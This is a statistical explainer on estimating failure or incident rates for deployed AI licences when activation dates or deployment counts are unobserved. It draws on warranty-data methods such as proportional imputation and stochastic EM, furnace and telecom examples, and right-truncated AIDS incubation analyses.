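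A standard way to measure this uncertainty is the profile likelihood. The analyst fixes δ at some value, finds the λ that fits best with it, and records the resulting likelihood relative to the overall maximum. Repeating this for many values of δ shows which ones the data can rule out. The usual approximate 95% interval includes every δ with a relative likelihood of at least 0.147 (Rubio, Espindola and Montoya, 2023, *On near-redundancy and identifiability of parametric hazard regression models under censoring*). In the example, this interval runs from about 0.013 to 0.046 a month. With every activation date known, the same 92 failures would give about 0.016 to 0.025, so most of the uncertainty comes from the missing dates rather than the small number of incidents.

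Rubio and colleagues call a model practically non-identifiable when its likelihood has a single peak but the interval for some parameter is unbounded in at least one direction. The 1,000-licence example does not have this problem, but smaller samples or more flexible distributions could. Rubio and colleagues studied ordinary right censoring in models that also include the characteristics of each unit, and in one simulated scenario the problem remained even with 1,000 units.

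Data with very few failures can have this effect even when the start dates are known. *Specifying Prior Distributions in Reliability Applications* (Tian, Lewis-Beck and colleagues, 2022) describes 1,703 bearing cages with recorded running times, six of which had fractured. The engineers wanted to know what fraction would fail by 8,000 hours, and the 95% interval for that fraction ran from 2.6% to 99.99%.

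Flatness also makes the likelihood hard to maximise numerically. Programs that maximise it directly move uphill and stop where the surface seems level. On a long, nearly level ridge, they may stop far from the top or keep moving along it without converging. Ye and Ng add that for most distributions the program can only approximate the integral in P(X + T > T0), and that the factor N − C magnifies any error. With 908 silent licences, an error of 0.1% in that probability changes the log-likelihood by about 0.9. The true log-likelihoods at incident rates of 0.02 and 0.03 differ by only 0.6, so a small numerical error could put the peak in the wrong place.

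To see when direct maximisation fails, Ye and Ng simulated batches of 2,000 units with exponential delays and Weibull lifetimes, which allow the failure rate to rise or fall with age. They varied the typical lifetime to change the share of units with missing data, and the maximisation failed to converge once that share exceeded roughly 80%. This finding comes from one set-up, and the example with two exponential distributions is easier because it needs no numerical integration. But 91% of the licences in that example are silent, and for the customer-service agent with 30 incidents among 1,000 licences the share would be 97%.

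Ghosh gets around the computing problem by filling in the missing data and fitting a simpler likelihood many times, as do Ye and Ng. This makes the likelihood's peak easier to find but adds no information about the silent licences, so a valid interval for δ in the example would still run from about 0.013 to 0.046.

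## Filling in unseen activation times by proportional imputation

If customers told the analyst which silent licences were in use, and since when, the problem would become routine. The likelihood would then split into two parts with no parameters in common:

- Activation: f_X(x) for every licence that has gone into use, times S_X(T0) for every licence that has not.
- Incidents: f_T(t) for every failed licence, times S_T(T0 − x) for every licence running without an incident.

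Standard software can fit each part separately as ordinary right-censored data. Ghosh's method, proportional imputation, fills in the missing activation times by drawing them at random from the current model. The analyst refits the model to the completed data, draws new activation times from the refitted model, and repeats both steps many times.

### The steps

1. Make a first guess at both distributions from the failed licences alone, as if their delays and times to incident were samples of all those shorter than T0. This is the crude calculation that gave an incident rate eight times too high in the 1,000-licence example.
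2. Estimate how many activations are unseen. The current model expects N·F_X(T0) activations by the cut-off date, where F_X(T0) = 1 − S_X(T0). The analyst has seen C of them, so N·F_X(T0) − C are missing.
3. Cut the period from 0 to T0 at the C observed activation times, which gives C + 1 intervals.
4. Share out the missing activations among the intervals. An interval from a to b gets a share in proportion to ½[S_T(T0 − a) + S_T(T0 − b)] × [F_X(b) − F_X(a)].
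5. Draw that many activation times within each interval from the current activation distribution. If an interval's share is 2.4, draw two times, then a third with probability 0.4.
6. Refit the activation distribution to the observed and drawn times together, with all other licences right-censored at T0.
7. Refit the incident distribution to the C observed times to incident, plus one right-censored time of T0 − x for each drawn activation time x. Leave out licences with no activation time, since they were never at risk.
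8. Go back to step 2 with the new estimates.

The analyst doesn't have to decide which silent licence gets which activation time. All the licences went on sale on the same day and follow the same distributions, so only the number and dates of activations matter.

The formula in step 4 approximates the probability that a licence goes into use between a and b and then has no incident before the cut-off date. F_X(b) − F_X(a) is the probability of activation in the interval. A licence activated at a must run for T0 − a without an incident, while one activated at b must run only for T0 − b. The true probability of staying unseen lies between those two survival probabilities, so Ghosh takes their average. This works well when the intervals are short, but less well when the observed activation times are sparse and leave long intervals. In the earlier example of six licences, the two observed activations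 in months 1 and 3 would leave a last interval of nine months.

A larger share of activations goes unseen in later intervals because deployments that started later have had less time to fail. By month 12, a licence activated in month 1 has had eleven months to produce an incident, while one activated in month 11 has had only one. Ghosh proves that the probability of an activation staying unseen never falls from one interval to the next, whatever the distribution of times to incident.

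In the 1,000-licence example, the failed licences were activated after 3.3 months on average, and the unseen ones after 5.1 months. If the analyst assumed that the unseen licences had the same distribution of activation dates as the failed ones, they would average about 8.7 months of exposure instead of 6.9, and the estimated incident rate would be 0.016 a month instead of 0.020.

### One pass through the thousand licences

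Suppose the current model has the true rates, 0.1 a month for activation and 0.02 a month for incidents. The expected number of activations by month 12 is then 699. The analyst has seen 92 failures, so 607 activations are missing. The real procedure would divide the year into 93 intervals, but three are enough to show the calculation.

For the first four months, S_T(12) is 0.787 and S_T(8) is 0.852, which average 0.819. Multiplying by the 0.330 probability of activation in that period gives 0.270. The same calculation gives 0.196 for the second period and 0.142 for the third. The first period therefore gets 607 × 0.270 / (0.270 + 0.196 + 0.142), or about 269 of the missing activations.

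| Month of activation | Expected activations | Unseen | Share unseen | Average months in use | Deployment-months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 330 | 269 | 82% | 10.1 | 2,721 |
| 4 to 8 | 221 | 196 | 88% | 6.1 | 1,194 |
| 8 to 12 | 148 | 142 | 96% | 2.1 | 299 |
| Total | 699 | 607 | 87% | 6.9 | 4,215 |

Some columns do not add up exactly because of rounding. The number of unseen activations falls over the year because fewer licences are left to activate, even though their share rises.

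The unseen deployments add 4,215 deployment-months to the 386 from the failed licences. The new incident rate is

92 / (386 + 4,215) = 92 / 4,601 = 0.020 a month

and the new activation rate is 699 activations divided by 6,988 licence-months of waiting, or 0.100. The pass has returned the rates it started with, so the procedure can settle at the true values when the data match their expected values.

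An analyst with real data would have to start from the crude estimates, which in this example are about 0.25 a month for activation and 0.16 for incidents. If we replace the random draws with their averages, the model gives 953 expected activations on the first pass, so the analyst fills in 861 unseen ones with 7.1 months of exposure each. The estimated incident rate then drops to 0.014 and the activation rate to 0.19. This pass therefore turns an eightfold overestimate of the incident rate into an underestimate of about 30%.

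The estimates then improve very slowly. After 100 passes the activation rate is still about 0.12 and the incident rate about 0.018, and the activation rate takes roughly 300 passes to come within 2% of the true value. This happens because data drawn from a model tend to support that model. Only the 92 real records move the estimates towards the true values, and their effect is weak.

Ghosh usually ran 1,000 passes, discarded the first 100, and averaged the rest. That would work reasonably well here. The alternative is to stop once every estimate has changed by less than 0.05% over five passes. This is riskier, because the estimates can meet that condition by chance while they are still drifting.

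### Simulated batches

Ghosh tested the method on simulated batches of 200 units with known true parameters. Three of the results are below, all with a cut-off of 6 time units. A Weibull distribution's shape parameter is above 1 if the rate rises with time and below 1 if it falls, and its scale parameter is the time by which 63% of events have happened.

| True activation delay | True time to failure | Failures seen | Unseen activations (true / average filled in) | Crude estimates | Final estimates |
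|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| exponential, rate 0.2 | exponential, rate 0.2 | 75 | 67 / 60 | rates 0.43 and 0.51 | rates 0.19 and 0.23 |
| exponential, rate 0.7 | Weibull, shape 2, scale 5 | 111 | 84 / 88 | rate 1.05; shape 1.21, scale 1,710 | rate 0.66; shape 2.03, scale 5.04 |
| Weibull, shape 1.5, scale 4 | exponential, rate 0.5 | 107 | 47 / 35 | shape 2.51, scale 5.15; rate 0.74 | shape 1.51, scale 3.38; rate 0.44 |

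In the first batch the two rates were equal, and an analyst who knows this can easily maximise the exact likelihood, which gave 0.22 for the common rate. Proportional imputation did not use this knowledge but gave similar estimates of 0.19 and 0.23. The second batch shows that the method can recover from a bad starting value. The crude estimate of the lifetime scale was more than 300 times too large, but the final estimate was within 1% of the true value.

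The third result is worse. The estimated scale of the activation delay was 3.38 instead of 4, so the modelled activation times were too early. This would overstate the units' exposure and lower the estimated failure rate, which was indeed too low, at 0.44 instead of 0.5. But the published figures for this batch are inconsistent, so at least one of them is probably a mistake. A shape of 1.51 and a scale of 3.38 imply about 181 activations by the cut-off, which means the method should have filled in about 74, not 35.

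Each row describes a single simulated batch, so a reader cannot tell whether an error is systematic or due to chance. Ye and Ng ran the same method on many simulated batches, including some with the same settings as the third row. For those settings, the estimates averaged about 3.79 for the scale and 0.47 for the failure rate. Both averages are off in the same direction as Ghosh's estimates but by less, which suggests that Ghosh's poor result was partly bias and partly chance.

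They also tried the first row's rates of 0.2 with a cut-off of 5. The method's average error for the failure rate was −0.02, but its root-mean-square error, which measures the typical size of the error in one batch, was 0.094, almost half of the true rate. Ghosh's estimates for the first batch were therefore closer than one should expect from 200 units.

Ye and Ng suggest that the bias might come from sharing out the draws interval by interval. Step 2 may also contribute, because it subtracts C from the expected number of activations, whereas the likelihood implies multiplying the number of silent units by the chance that a silent unit is in use. The two calculations agree only when the number of failures equals the number the current model expects.

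### The furnace parts

The real data came from 400 residential furnace components that a company made during one week in May 2001. Within seven years of manufacture, 133 had failed. The company's engineers thought an exponential distribution was suitable for the installation delay and a Weibull distribution for the time to failure.

Ghosh divided the installation times and failure times by their standard deviations to make the calculation more stable. The estimates were an installation rate of 0.57, a Weibull shape of 0.81 and a Weibull scale of 14.47. The rate and scale are in rescaled time, not months or years. The scale is the age by which about 63% of parts would have failed, and it is an extrapolation because far fewer had failed. The shape does not depend on the time unit, and a value below 1 means that the failure rate fell with age.

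The method filled in about 260 installations per pass, so about 393 of the 400 parts in the model were in homes by the end of the study. At a rate of 0.57, installing all but seven parts takes about 7.1 units of rescaled time. One unit is therefore roughly a year, and the average delay was about 1.7 years.

When Ghosh used an exponential distribution for the time to failure instead, the estimated failure rate fell from a crude initial value of 0.51 to a final value of 0.079. The two fitted lifetime distributions looked much alike.

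To check the models, Ghosh refitted them at a series of earlier cut-off dates, six months apart, and compared the number of failures they predicted with the number that had occurred. The models with imputation came much closer than the crude ones, even early in the product's life, when there were few failures. The Weibull version did slightly better than the exponential one.

This is good evidence against the crude calculation, but weaker evidence that the failure rate is right. The number of failures depends on both activation and failure rates, so errors in the two can cancel. In the 1,000-licence example, models with incident rates of 0.02 and 0.045 predict 92 and 95 failures in the first year, so comparing totals could not distinguish them.

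The furnace data were also a fairly easy case by the end of the study. Under the model, about 260 of the 267 silent parts were in use, so the main uncertainty was when they had started. In the AI example, only about two-thirds of the silent licences are in use after a year, and the analyst has to estimate that share as well as the activation dates.

### Why the reported spreads are too small to be error bars

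Ghosh reports a standard deviation for each estimate, which measures how much the estimate varied over the last 900 passes. Every pass used the same 133 failures and changed only the filled-in installation times, so the standard deviation doesn't measure how different the result might have been with another batch of 400 parts.

The distinction is large for the furnace data, as the standard errors from Ye and Ng's reanalysis show:

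| Parameter | Ghosh's spread between passes | Ye and Ng's standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Installation rate | 0.014 | 0.053 |
| Weibull scale | 0.4 | 2.42 |
| Weibull shape | 0.004 | 0.078 |

The standard errors are about 4, 6 and 20 times larger than the spreads. An analyst who used the spread for the shape as a standard error would get a 95% interval of about 0.80 to 0.82 and would be very confident that the failure rate falls with age. With a standard error of 0.078, the interval is about 0.66 to 0.96.

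Sampling interval by interval makes the spread especially small. Apart from the rounding in step 5, the current model fixes the number of activations in each interval, so successive passes can differ only slightly. In the 1,000-licence example, repeating one pass with new draws would typically change the total exposure by less than 2%, which is far less than the width of the likelihood interval for the incident rate.

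Running more passes does not help, because it only makes the average over passes more precise.

### What would play each role for AI licences

No published work appears to have applied proportional imputation to AI systems as of December 2026. More generally, *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2021) proposed adapting traditional reliability engineering methods for failure-time data to AI and discussed what data this would need.

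Existing survival analyses of AI either avoid the problem of unseen activation or leave it out. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) fits survival curves and hazard models to AI agents in test episodes. The event is a "claim" by the agent, which ends its run, and agents that have made no claim by step 20 are right-censored at that step. Every episode has a known first step, so there is no activation delay to estimate.

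The recall studies are closer to the licence problem, although they also leave out the activation delay. Ren and colleagues fitted a Weibull model, as an engineer might for furnace parts. But the unit in these studies is the product rather than the copy in use, and the two counts can differ greatly. The 109 recalls that Lee and colleagues attribute to diagnostic or measurement errors covered 935,063 units.

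To use proportional imputation on AI licences, an analyst would need a counterpart for each part of the furnace problem.

| Role in the method | Furnace parts | AI licences |
|---|---|---|
| Number of units, N | parts in one week's batch | licences or seats in one set of sales |
| Start of the clock | manufacture | sale, or the date the user gets access |
| Activation | installation in a home | first use that could lead to the incident |
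| Failure record | warranty claim with both dates | incident report with both dates |
| Form of the activation delay | engineers' experience | adoption records from similar products |
| Form of the time to incident | engineers' experience | little to go on so far |

The failure record may be the hardest to replace. A customer with a broken furnace has a financial reason to file a claim, and the claim shows when the part went into use. People who report AI incidents often have no financial reason to do so and may not know when the system went into use.

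Public incident collections do not supply N. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of publicly disclosed failures of AI agents, warns that none of its counts estimates how often agents fail, because it samples disclosures rather than deployed systems. Imputation is therefore impossible with its data unless sales figures for the same products are available.

When N is missing, some researchers use a proxy for exposure. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, divided driverless-car incidents by the autonomous miles recorded in California. For deepfakes, they counted the GitHub stars of eight popular open-source projects and assumed that each star lost half its weight every 24 months. This requires no activation dates, but it gives a rate per star, and nobody knows how many users there are per star. Abraham and colleagues conclude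 that current incident reporting doesn't allow exact estimates of how likely a harm is.

### What seat records could add

Buyers of AI software can often see more than the furnace company could. According to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for Copilot user management*, the record for each seat of its AI coding assistant shows when the seat was created and when it was last active, but not when it was first used. Only an enterprise's owners and billing managers can see these records for the whole enterprise. Microsoft's usage report for its office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, also gives each licensed user's last activity date and includes users who have never been active.

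A last activity date is less useful than a first one, but it would still improve the imputation. If a silent seat was last active in month 9, it was activated by then, so the analyst can count it as activated and draw its activation time from months 0 to 9. The analyst can also stop counting exposure at month 9, since the seat has been idle from then on, while the original method would count exposure to month 12. Most seats with no recorded activity would go into the group still waiting for activation.

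A seat with a blank record may still have been used. GitHub records activity in a code editor only if the user has telemetry switched on, and Microsoft warns that the date can be missing for someone who used Copilot only within the first 24 hours of getting a licence. An administrator could estimate activation dates much more closely by saving the report every month, since the first report that shows activity for a seat would place its activation within about a month. An outside analyst would need the customer to share these reports.

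Without additional information about activation delays, the low number of incidents is a serious obstacle. Ghosh found that the estimates settled quickly except when fewer than 20% of the units had failed. The share that failed was at least 23.5% in the published simulations, and it was 33% in the furnace data. It is only 9% in the 1,000-licence example, so these tests give little reason to trust the method there.

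## Fitting by stochastic EM and adding outside data on delays

Four years after Ghosh, Ye and Ng published a different way of filling in the missing data, based on expectation–maximisation (EM). EM is a standard method for incomplete data that alternates between averaging over the missing values and refitting the model. When activation is unseen, those averages have no convenient formula. Simulating them also works poorly, because the likelihood is so flat that a small error in the averages changes the estimates a lot. Stochastic EM, which Celeux and Diebolt proposed in 1985, replaces the averages with a single random draw of all the missing data.

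### One pass of the method

1. Draw an activation delay x and a time to incident t from the current model.
2. If x + t is less than T0, discard the pair, because the analyst would have seen that failure. Otherwise give the pair to a silent licence.
3. Repeat until all N − C silent licences have a pair.
4. Refit both distributions to all N pairs, real and drawn, as if the data were complete.
5. Start again from the new model. After many passes, discard the early estimates and average the rest.

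Discarding the visible failures leaves pairs with exactly the distribution that silent licences have under the current model. It also wastes few draws when most licences are silent. In the 1,000-licence example, about 9% of pairs drawn from the true model are discarded, so about 1,000 draws are enough to fill in the 908 silent licences. A poor starting model can waste many more draws, which is why Ye and Ng advise starting with long delays or long lifetimes. In this example, starting with the crude estimates from the failed licences alone would waste 68% of draws.

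Proportional imputation fixes the number of active licences in advance and draws activation times only for those. Stochastic EM draws both times for every silent licence, including those not yet activated. These draws determine the number of unseen activations, which doesn't have to be divided among intervals.

The estimates move slowly because most of the data in each refit are invented. With the true rates in the example, the 1,000 times to incident add up to 50,000 months on average, which gives the correct rate of 1,000 / 50,000 = 0.02 a month. Only 386 of those months come from real records, so an error in the starting values takes about 150 passes to halve.

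Ye and Ng found that discarding the first 100 passes and averaging the next 1,000 was sufficient when a moderate share of the data is missing. They recommend plotting each estimate against the pass number to check that it has stopped drifting. For the 1,000 licences, averaging over 1,000 passes would still leave random noise of roughly 40% of the standard error. Averaging over 100,000 passes would reduce the noise to below 5%.

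### When reports stop after a fixed period

Many manufacturers hear about failures only while a product is under warranty. An AI vendor might log incidents only during a support period that begins when the customer activates the tool. If this period has length τ, the analyst sees a failure only when X + T < T0 and T < τ. Ghosh's method does not allow for the second condition, but adding it to stochastic EM changes only the test for discarding a pair.

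The table applies the test to four draws, with a cut-off of 12 months and a support period of 6.

| Delay x | Time to incident t | Meaning | No reporting limit | Six-month limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | incident in month 8, during support | discard | discard |
| 2 | 8 | incident in month 10, after support ended | discard | keep |
| 9 | 20 | in use, no incident yet | keep | keep |
| 15 | 4 | not yet activated | keep | keep |

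With this limit, the vendor in the 1,000-licence example would hear of only about 67 of the 92 failures. An analyst who ignored the limit would count the licences with the other 25 failures as having had no incident, and would underestimate the rate.

Ye and Ng tried the method on 589 car components with an 18-month warranty, 66 of which led to claims within 54 months. The estimated Weibull shape was 1.79, with a standard error of 0.224, so the failure rate clearly rises with age. The fitted lifetimes imply about 65 failures under warranty, close to the 66 claims. The estimated scale of 59.5 months is much less certain because it lies far beyond the 18 months in which failures could be observed.

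They also compared several distributions using Akaike's information criterion, which measures fit with a penalty for extra parameters. Lower scores are better. With Weibull lifetimes, an exponential delay scored 1,179.0 and a lognormal delay 1,165.0. A gap of 14 is strong evidence against the exponential delay, which engineers had chosen for the furnace parts.

### Standard errors that count the missing data

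An analyst who took the standard error from a single refit would treat the drawn data as real. In the 1,000-licence example, this would give a standard error of 0.0006 for the incident rate, as if all 1,000 licences had already failed on known dates. The missing-information principle corrects this by subtracting what the analyst does not know:

information in the observed data = average information in the completed data − variance of the score

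The score is the slope of the completed data's log-likelihood at the final estimates. If some draws of the missing data favor higher values of a parameter and others favor lower values, the score varies a lot between draws, and the observed data contain little information about that parameter.

For the incident rate, the completed data contain 1,000 / 0.02² = 2,500,000 units of information. Subtracting the variance of the score, about 2,287,000, leaves 213,000. If the activation rate is known, the standard error is one over the square root of this, or 0.0022. But the analyst must estimate the activation rate from the same data, and calculating for both rates together gives a standard error of 0.0058, about nine times the 0.0006 obtained by treating the completed data as observed.

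The answer is a small difference between two large numbers, so estimating it accurately takes many draws. Ye and Ng used 100,000 completed data sets for the furnace parts. In the 1,000-licence example, even that many would give an imprecise standard error if the analyst computed one score per data set. Because the licences are independent, the analyst can more efficiently compute the variance for a single silent licence and multiply it by 908.

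An interval based on a standard error is also symmetrical, but the likelihood here is far from symmetrical. The estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives 0.009 to 0.031 a month, whereas the profile likelihood gave 0.013 to 0.046. The symmetrical interval understates the highest plausible rate, which is usually the limit that matters most for safety.

### How the two methods compare

Ye and Ng ran both methods on simulated data with independent delays and lifetimes and no warranty limit. The table gives the root-mean-square error of the main lifetime parameter, which is the scale for Weibull lifetimes and the rate for exponential ones.

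| Activation delay | Time to failure | Cut-off | Imputation | Stochastic EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exponential, rate 0.7 | Weibull, scale 5, shape 2 | 6 | 0.383 | 0.350 |
| exponential, rate 0.7 | Weibull, scale 5, shape 2 | 4 | 1.021 | 0.864 |
| Weibull, scale 4, shape 1.5 | exponential, rate 0.5 | 6 | 0.060 | 0.075 |
| Weibull, scale 4, shape 1.5 | exponential, rate 0.5 | 4 | 0.313 | 0.150 |
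| exponential, rate 0.2 | exponential, rate 0.2 | 5 | 0.094 | 0.076 |
| exponential, rate 0.4 | exponential, rate 0.7 | 4 | 0.119 | 0.101 |

Stochastic EM had a smaller error than imputation for every parameter in five of the six settings, though sometimes only slightly. In the sixth, which had a Weibull delay, exponential lifetimes and a cut-off of 6, imputation had the smaller error for all three parameters. For the scale of the delay, the error was 0.287 with imputation and 0.380 with stochastic EM. For the shape, it was 0.136 with imputation and 0.144 with stochastic EM.

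Imputation did well in that setting despite its bias, because its estimates of the delay scale varied half as much from batch to batch as those of stochastic EM. It lost this advantage when less data was available. With a cut-off of 4 instead of 6, its error for the delay scale rose to 2.69, compared with 0.83 for stochastic EM.

All six settings are easier than the typical AI case, because about 26% to 61% of the units would fail by the cut-off. A separate set of simulations tested stochastic EM with far fewer failures. When 94.7% of 2,000 units were silent, leaving about 106 failures, the typical error in the lifetime scale was 26%. It fell to 13% with 20,000 units and the same share silent. When 97% of 2,000 units were silent, leaving about 60 failures, the error in the scale was so large that Ye and Ng consider the method to have broken down. The customer-service agent with 30 incidents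 among 1,000 licences also has 97% of its units silent, but half as many failures.

### The furnace parts again

Refitting the furnace data with stochastic EM took 12 seconds, compared with 72 for imputation on the same computer. The estimated installation rate stayed at 0.57, but the Weibull shape of the lifetime distribution rose from 0.81 to 0.95, and the scale rose from 14.47 to 19.59.

The change in shape matters because a Weibull failure rate is proportional to age raised to the power of the shape minus one. Ghosh's shape implies that the rate falls by 31% between the first and seventh years of use, while a shape of 0.95 implies a fall of only 9%. The 95% interval for the shape is now about 0.80 to 1.10, which allows anything from a fall of a third to a rise of a fifth.

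The data therefore no longer show that risk falls with age. A regulator would have reason to concentrate monitoring on new deployments and relax it later if the failure rate fell with age, but not if it were constant.

The new scale is harder to interpret. If the two analyses used the same time unit, roughly a year, the new fit predicts about 100 failures in seven years and Ghosh's fit predicts about 140, while the company saw 133. Either the analyses scaled the times differently or one of the published figures is wrong, so the larger scale is not good evidence that the parts last longer.

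### Twenty-six returns

The hardest test of the method used data on a telecommunications product from *Reliability estimation from field return data* by Wilson, Joyce and Lisay. The data covered 1,838 units, of which only 26 were returned within 18 months of shipping. For each return, the records gave only the sum of the installation delay, the time to failure and the reporting delay, by month.

To separate the three, the analysts used 100 installation delays and 100 reporting delays from an older product in the same family. They assumed that each kind of delay had the same distribution for both products. Wu, in *A review on coarse warranty data and analysis*, distinguishes this work from earlier research that handled delays in sales or in reporting, but not both. Wilson and colleagues fitted their model by Bayesian methods.

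Ye and Ng fitted the same data with stochastic EM, where each draw only needed to include a third time. The outside records entered the likelihood alongside the returns, so every refit of the delay distributions used them. The estimated delays averaged about 3.9 months for installation and about a week for reporting, and these estimates were quite precise. But the estimated lifetime scale was 720.7 months with a standard error of 683, and the lifetime estimates had not settled during a run of 100,000 passes.

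The outside records could not fix this because they contain no failures. They contain information on how long the units had been running, but none on how the failure rate changes over the following decades. The estimated scale is about 60 years, but the data cover only 18 months, in which 1.4% of the units were returned. Moving the shape one standard error in either direction, while keeping the expected number of returns at 26, gives scales of about 19 and 270 years.

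The data are still enough for a useful estimate of the failure rate if we assume it is constant. Subtracting the average delays leaves about 14 months of running time per unit, or roughly 25,500 unit-months in total. With 26 returns, the estimated rate is 0.001 failures per unit-month, with a 95% interval of about 0.0007 to 0.0015. This calculation requires the outside delay data, and an insurer writing a one-year policy might need only this estimate.

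### Choosing a method

If both distributions are exponential and reports have no time limit, an analyst can maximise the exact likelihood directly and plot its profile without needing either method.

For other distributions, stochastic EM is the better default. It is also the natural choice when reports stop after a fixed period or when some activation dates are known. Imputation did better in one simulated setting, but an analyst with real data cannot tell whether that setting applies, because the true distributions are unknown. Imputation is now mainly useful as a check, since a large difference between the two results is a sign that the data are weak.

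If the lifetime estimates keep drifting, or if about 97% of the licences in a batch of one or two thousand are silent, the analyst should stop estimating how risk changes with age. It is more defensible to assume a constant rate over the observed period and combine it with outside data on delays. *Augmenting the Unreturned for Field Data With Information on Returned Failures Only* (Ye and Tang, 2016) offers a related algorithm for data that contain only the failures.

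Whatever the method, it is worth first running the software on simulated data with known rates. *Estimating a Service-Life Distribution Based on Production Counts and a Failure Database* describes a similar problem, in which a manufacturer had production counts and an imperfect list of rare failures. The analysts ran such a test before relying on their results.

### What a vendor could supply

The most useful addition is information about licences that have not failed. Warranty analysts often get it from a follow-up sample. According to Wu, they pick unfailed units at random and find out how long each has been in use through customer surveys, reply cards or inspections. An AI vendor could do the same using its account records.

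Stochastic EM can use such records directly. If a sampled licence went into use in month 3 and has had no incident by month 12, the analyst keeps the known activation date and draws only the time to incident, which must be longer than nine months.

A small sample of delays makes the estimated incident rate much more precise. The table shows the estimate's standard error in the 1,000-licence example, where the true rate is 0.02 a month.

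| What the vendor supplies | Standard error |
|---|---|
| nothing | 0.0058 |
| activation status and date for 30 random silent licences | 0.0033 |
| activation status and date for 100 random silent licences | 0.0025 |
| only the number of licences activated by month 12 | 0.0021 |
| the activation date of every licence | 0.0021 |

A single count does as well as 1,000 dates, and a vendor could publish it without identifying any customers. But this holds only if the delay is exponential, since you cannot tell from one count whether activations came steadily or in bursts. A sample of dates would reveal a poor fit, such as the one in the NHS programme, where delays did not follow a plain exponential. It would also support a richer model of the delay. *Modeling the number of hidden events subject to observation delay* (2018) allows for seasons, promotions and holidays in product sales, which the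 simple distributions leave out. Staff training courses might have a similar effect on activations of AI software.

The sample has to be random. A vendor that supplied dates for its showcase customers would probably be describing its fastest adopters. If their average delay was 5 months when the true average was 10, and the analyst relied on that figure, the estimated incident rate would fall by about a third, from 0.020 to about 0.013 a month, and the product would look safer than it is.

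## When the number of deployments is unknown too

The calculations so far used N, the number of licences sold. Many vendors keep that number private, and a model that anyone can download has no sales to count. An analyst without N has data only on the licences that failed by the cut-off date, which form a right-truncated sample.

The likelihood loses its factor for silent licences, since nobody knows how many there are. Each failed licence now contributes

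f_X(x) f_T(t) / P(X + T ≤ T0)

which is the density of its two dates, given that it failed early enough to be seen. Nothing in this formula refers to the deployments that did not fail.

### Infections that nobody could count

Medical statisticians met this problem in the 1980s, when contaminated blood transfusions infected people with HIV. *Nonparametric Analysis of Truncated Survival-Data, with Application to AIDS* (Lagakos, Barraj and DeGruttola, 1988) used records only of people who had already developed AIDS, and the total number infected was unknown. The transfusion corresponds to the activation, and AIDS to the incident. The *coxrt vignette*, a guide to software for right-truncated data, analyses patients who were infected from January 1983 and had developed AIDS by 30 June 1986. Those data could not include incubation periods longer than 3.5 years, although many people take longer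 to develop AIDS.

Lagakos and colleagues solved part of the problem by measuring time backwards, which turns right truncation into the more familiar left truncation. In an invented example, thirty deployments have failed, and the analyst groups them by the number of months between activation and the cut-off date.

| Months available | Failed in month 1 | Failed in month 2 | Failed in month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
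| 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | not observable |
| 1 | 8 | not observable | not observable |

Two-thirds of these failures came in the first month of use, but that overstates how early failures come, because eight of the deployments had no time to fail later. The reverse-time method starts with the longest delay. Of the 10 failures with three months available, 8 (80%) came in the first two months. Of the 20 failures that came in the first two months and had at least two months available, 12 (60%) came in month 1. Therefore, of failures within the first three months, 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% come in month 1, 32% in month 2 and 20% in month 3.

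These percentages describe only deployments that fail within three months. They would be the same whether 1% or 90% of all deployments failed in that time. This is because multiplying the probability of failure at every age by the same constant changes the top and bottom of the likelihood equally, so the constant cancels, as Seaman, Presanis and Jackson (2021) show in *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*. The share of deployments that fail is therefore not identifiable, which means that even unlimited data of this kind would not determine it.

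Kalbfleisch and Lawless (1989), in *Inference Based on Retrospective Ascertainment*, modelled infections as a Poisson process whose rate could change over time. They still had trouble estimating the total number infected and the percentiles of the incubation period. According to Seaman and colleagues, this model gives the same estimates of the incubation period as one that treats the number of cases as fixed.

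Missing deployment counts also limit comparisons between groups. Kalbfleisch and Lawless (1991), in *Regression Models for Right Truncated Data with Applications to AIDS Incubation Times*, compared groups through the reverse-time hazard, which is the chance that an event happened at a given time if it had happened by then. For AI products, such a comparison can show which product's failures come sooner, among failures within the observation window. It can't distinguish two products whose failures have the same timing, even if one fails ten times as often as the other.

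Estimating an ordinary hazard ratio requires an assumption about the unobserved cases. In the AIDS data, the *coxrt vignette* estimates that the hazard for patients aged 59 or under was 3.2 times as high as for older patients if every older patient falls ill within 3.5 years, and 7.7 times as high if 55% of older patients take longer.

### What a distribution family adds

An analyst can get past this barrier by assuming a family of distributions. An exponential curve has only one parameter, so its visible part determines the rest. Weißbach and Wied (2020), in *Truncating the Exponential with a Uniform Distribution*, used this to study the lifetimes of German companies, knowing only the ages of those that became insolvent during a three-year window. They treated the number of companies in the hidden sample, n, as a second parameter. If units start at a steady rate over a period of G years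 before the window opens, the window lasts s years, and the failure rate is θ, the chance that a unit fails inside the window is

α = (1 − e^(−θs))(1 − e^(−θG)) / (Gθ)

and the estimate of n is the number of observed failures divided by α.

In the 1,000-licence example, the activation rate is 0.1 a month and the incident rate is 0.02. The chance that a licence fails in the first year is 0.092, so 92 failures imply 92 / 0.092 = 1,000 licences. But this calculation requires the incident rate, which the analyst must estimate from the failure dates alone when N is unknown. The standard error of that estimate is about 0.036 if the activation rate is known and about 0.040 if it isn't. When both the activation rate and N are known, it is 0.0022.

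The error of 0.036 is almost twice the true rate of 0.02, so the estimate is very imprecise. The 95% interval for the rate runs from zero to about 0.09 a month, and the matching number of licences runs from infinity down to about 290. In roughly 29% of data sets like this one, the best-fitting incident rate would be zero, with infinitely many licences.

A longer study greatly reduces the standard error. In this example, it falls to about 0.0027 after five years, because the failures then include deployments that ran for years, and a shortage of long lifetimes becomes visible. Weißbach and Wied's data had a similar advantage, since many of their companies were already old when the window opened, and allowing for truncation raised the standard error only moderately.

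That precision depends on the exponential form being right. *Estimating time-to-onset of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting databases* (Leroy, Dauxois and colleagues, 2014) fitted three families of distributions to 64 French cases of lymphoma in patients treated with anti-TNF drugs, which suppress inflammation. The longest time available between treatment and analysis was 529 weeks.

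| Distribution | Share of reactions within 529 weeks | Mean time to reaction | 95% interval for the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| exponential | 60% | 581 weeks | 264 to 7,528 weeks |
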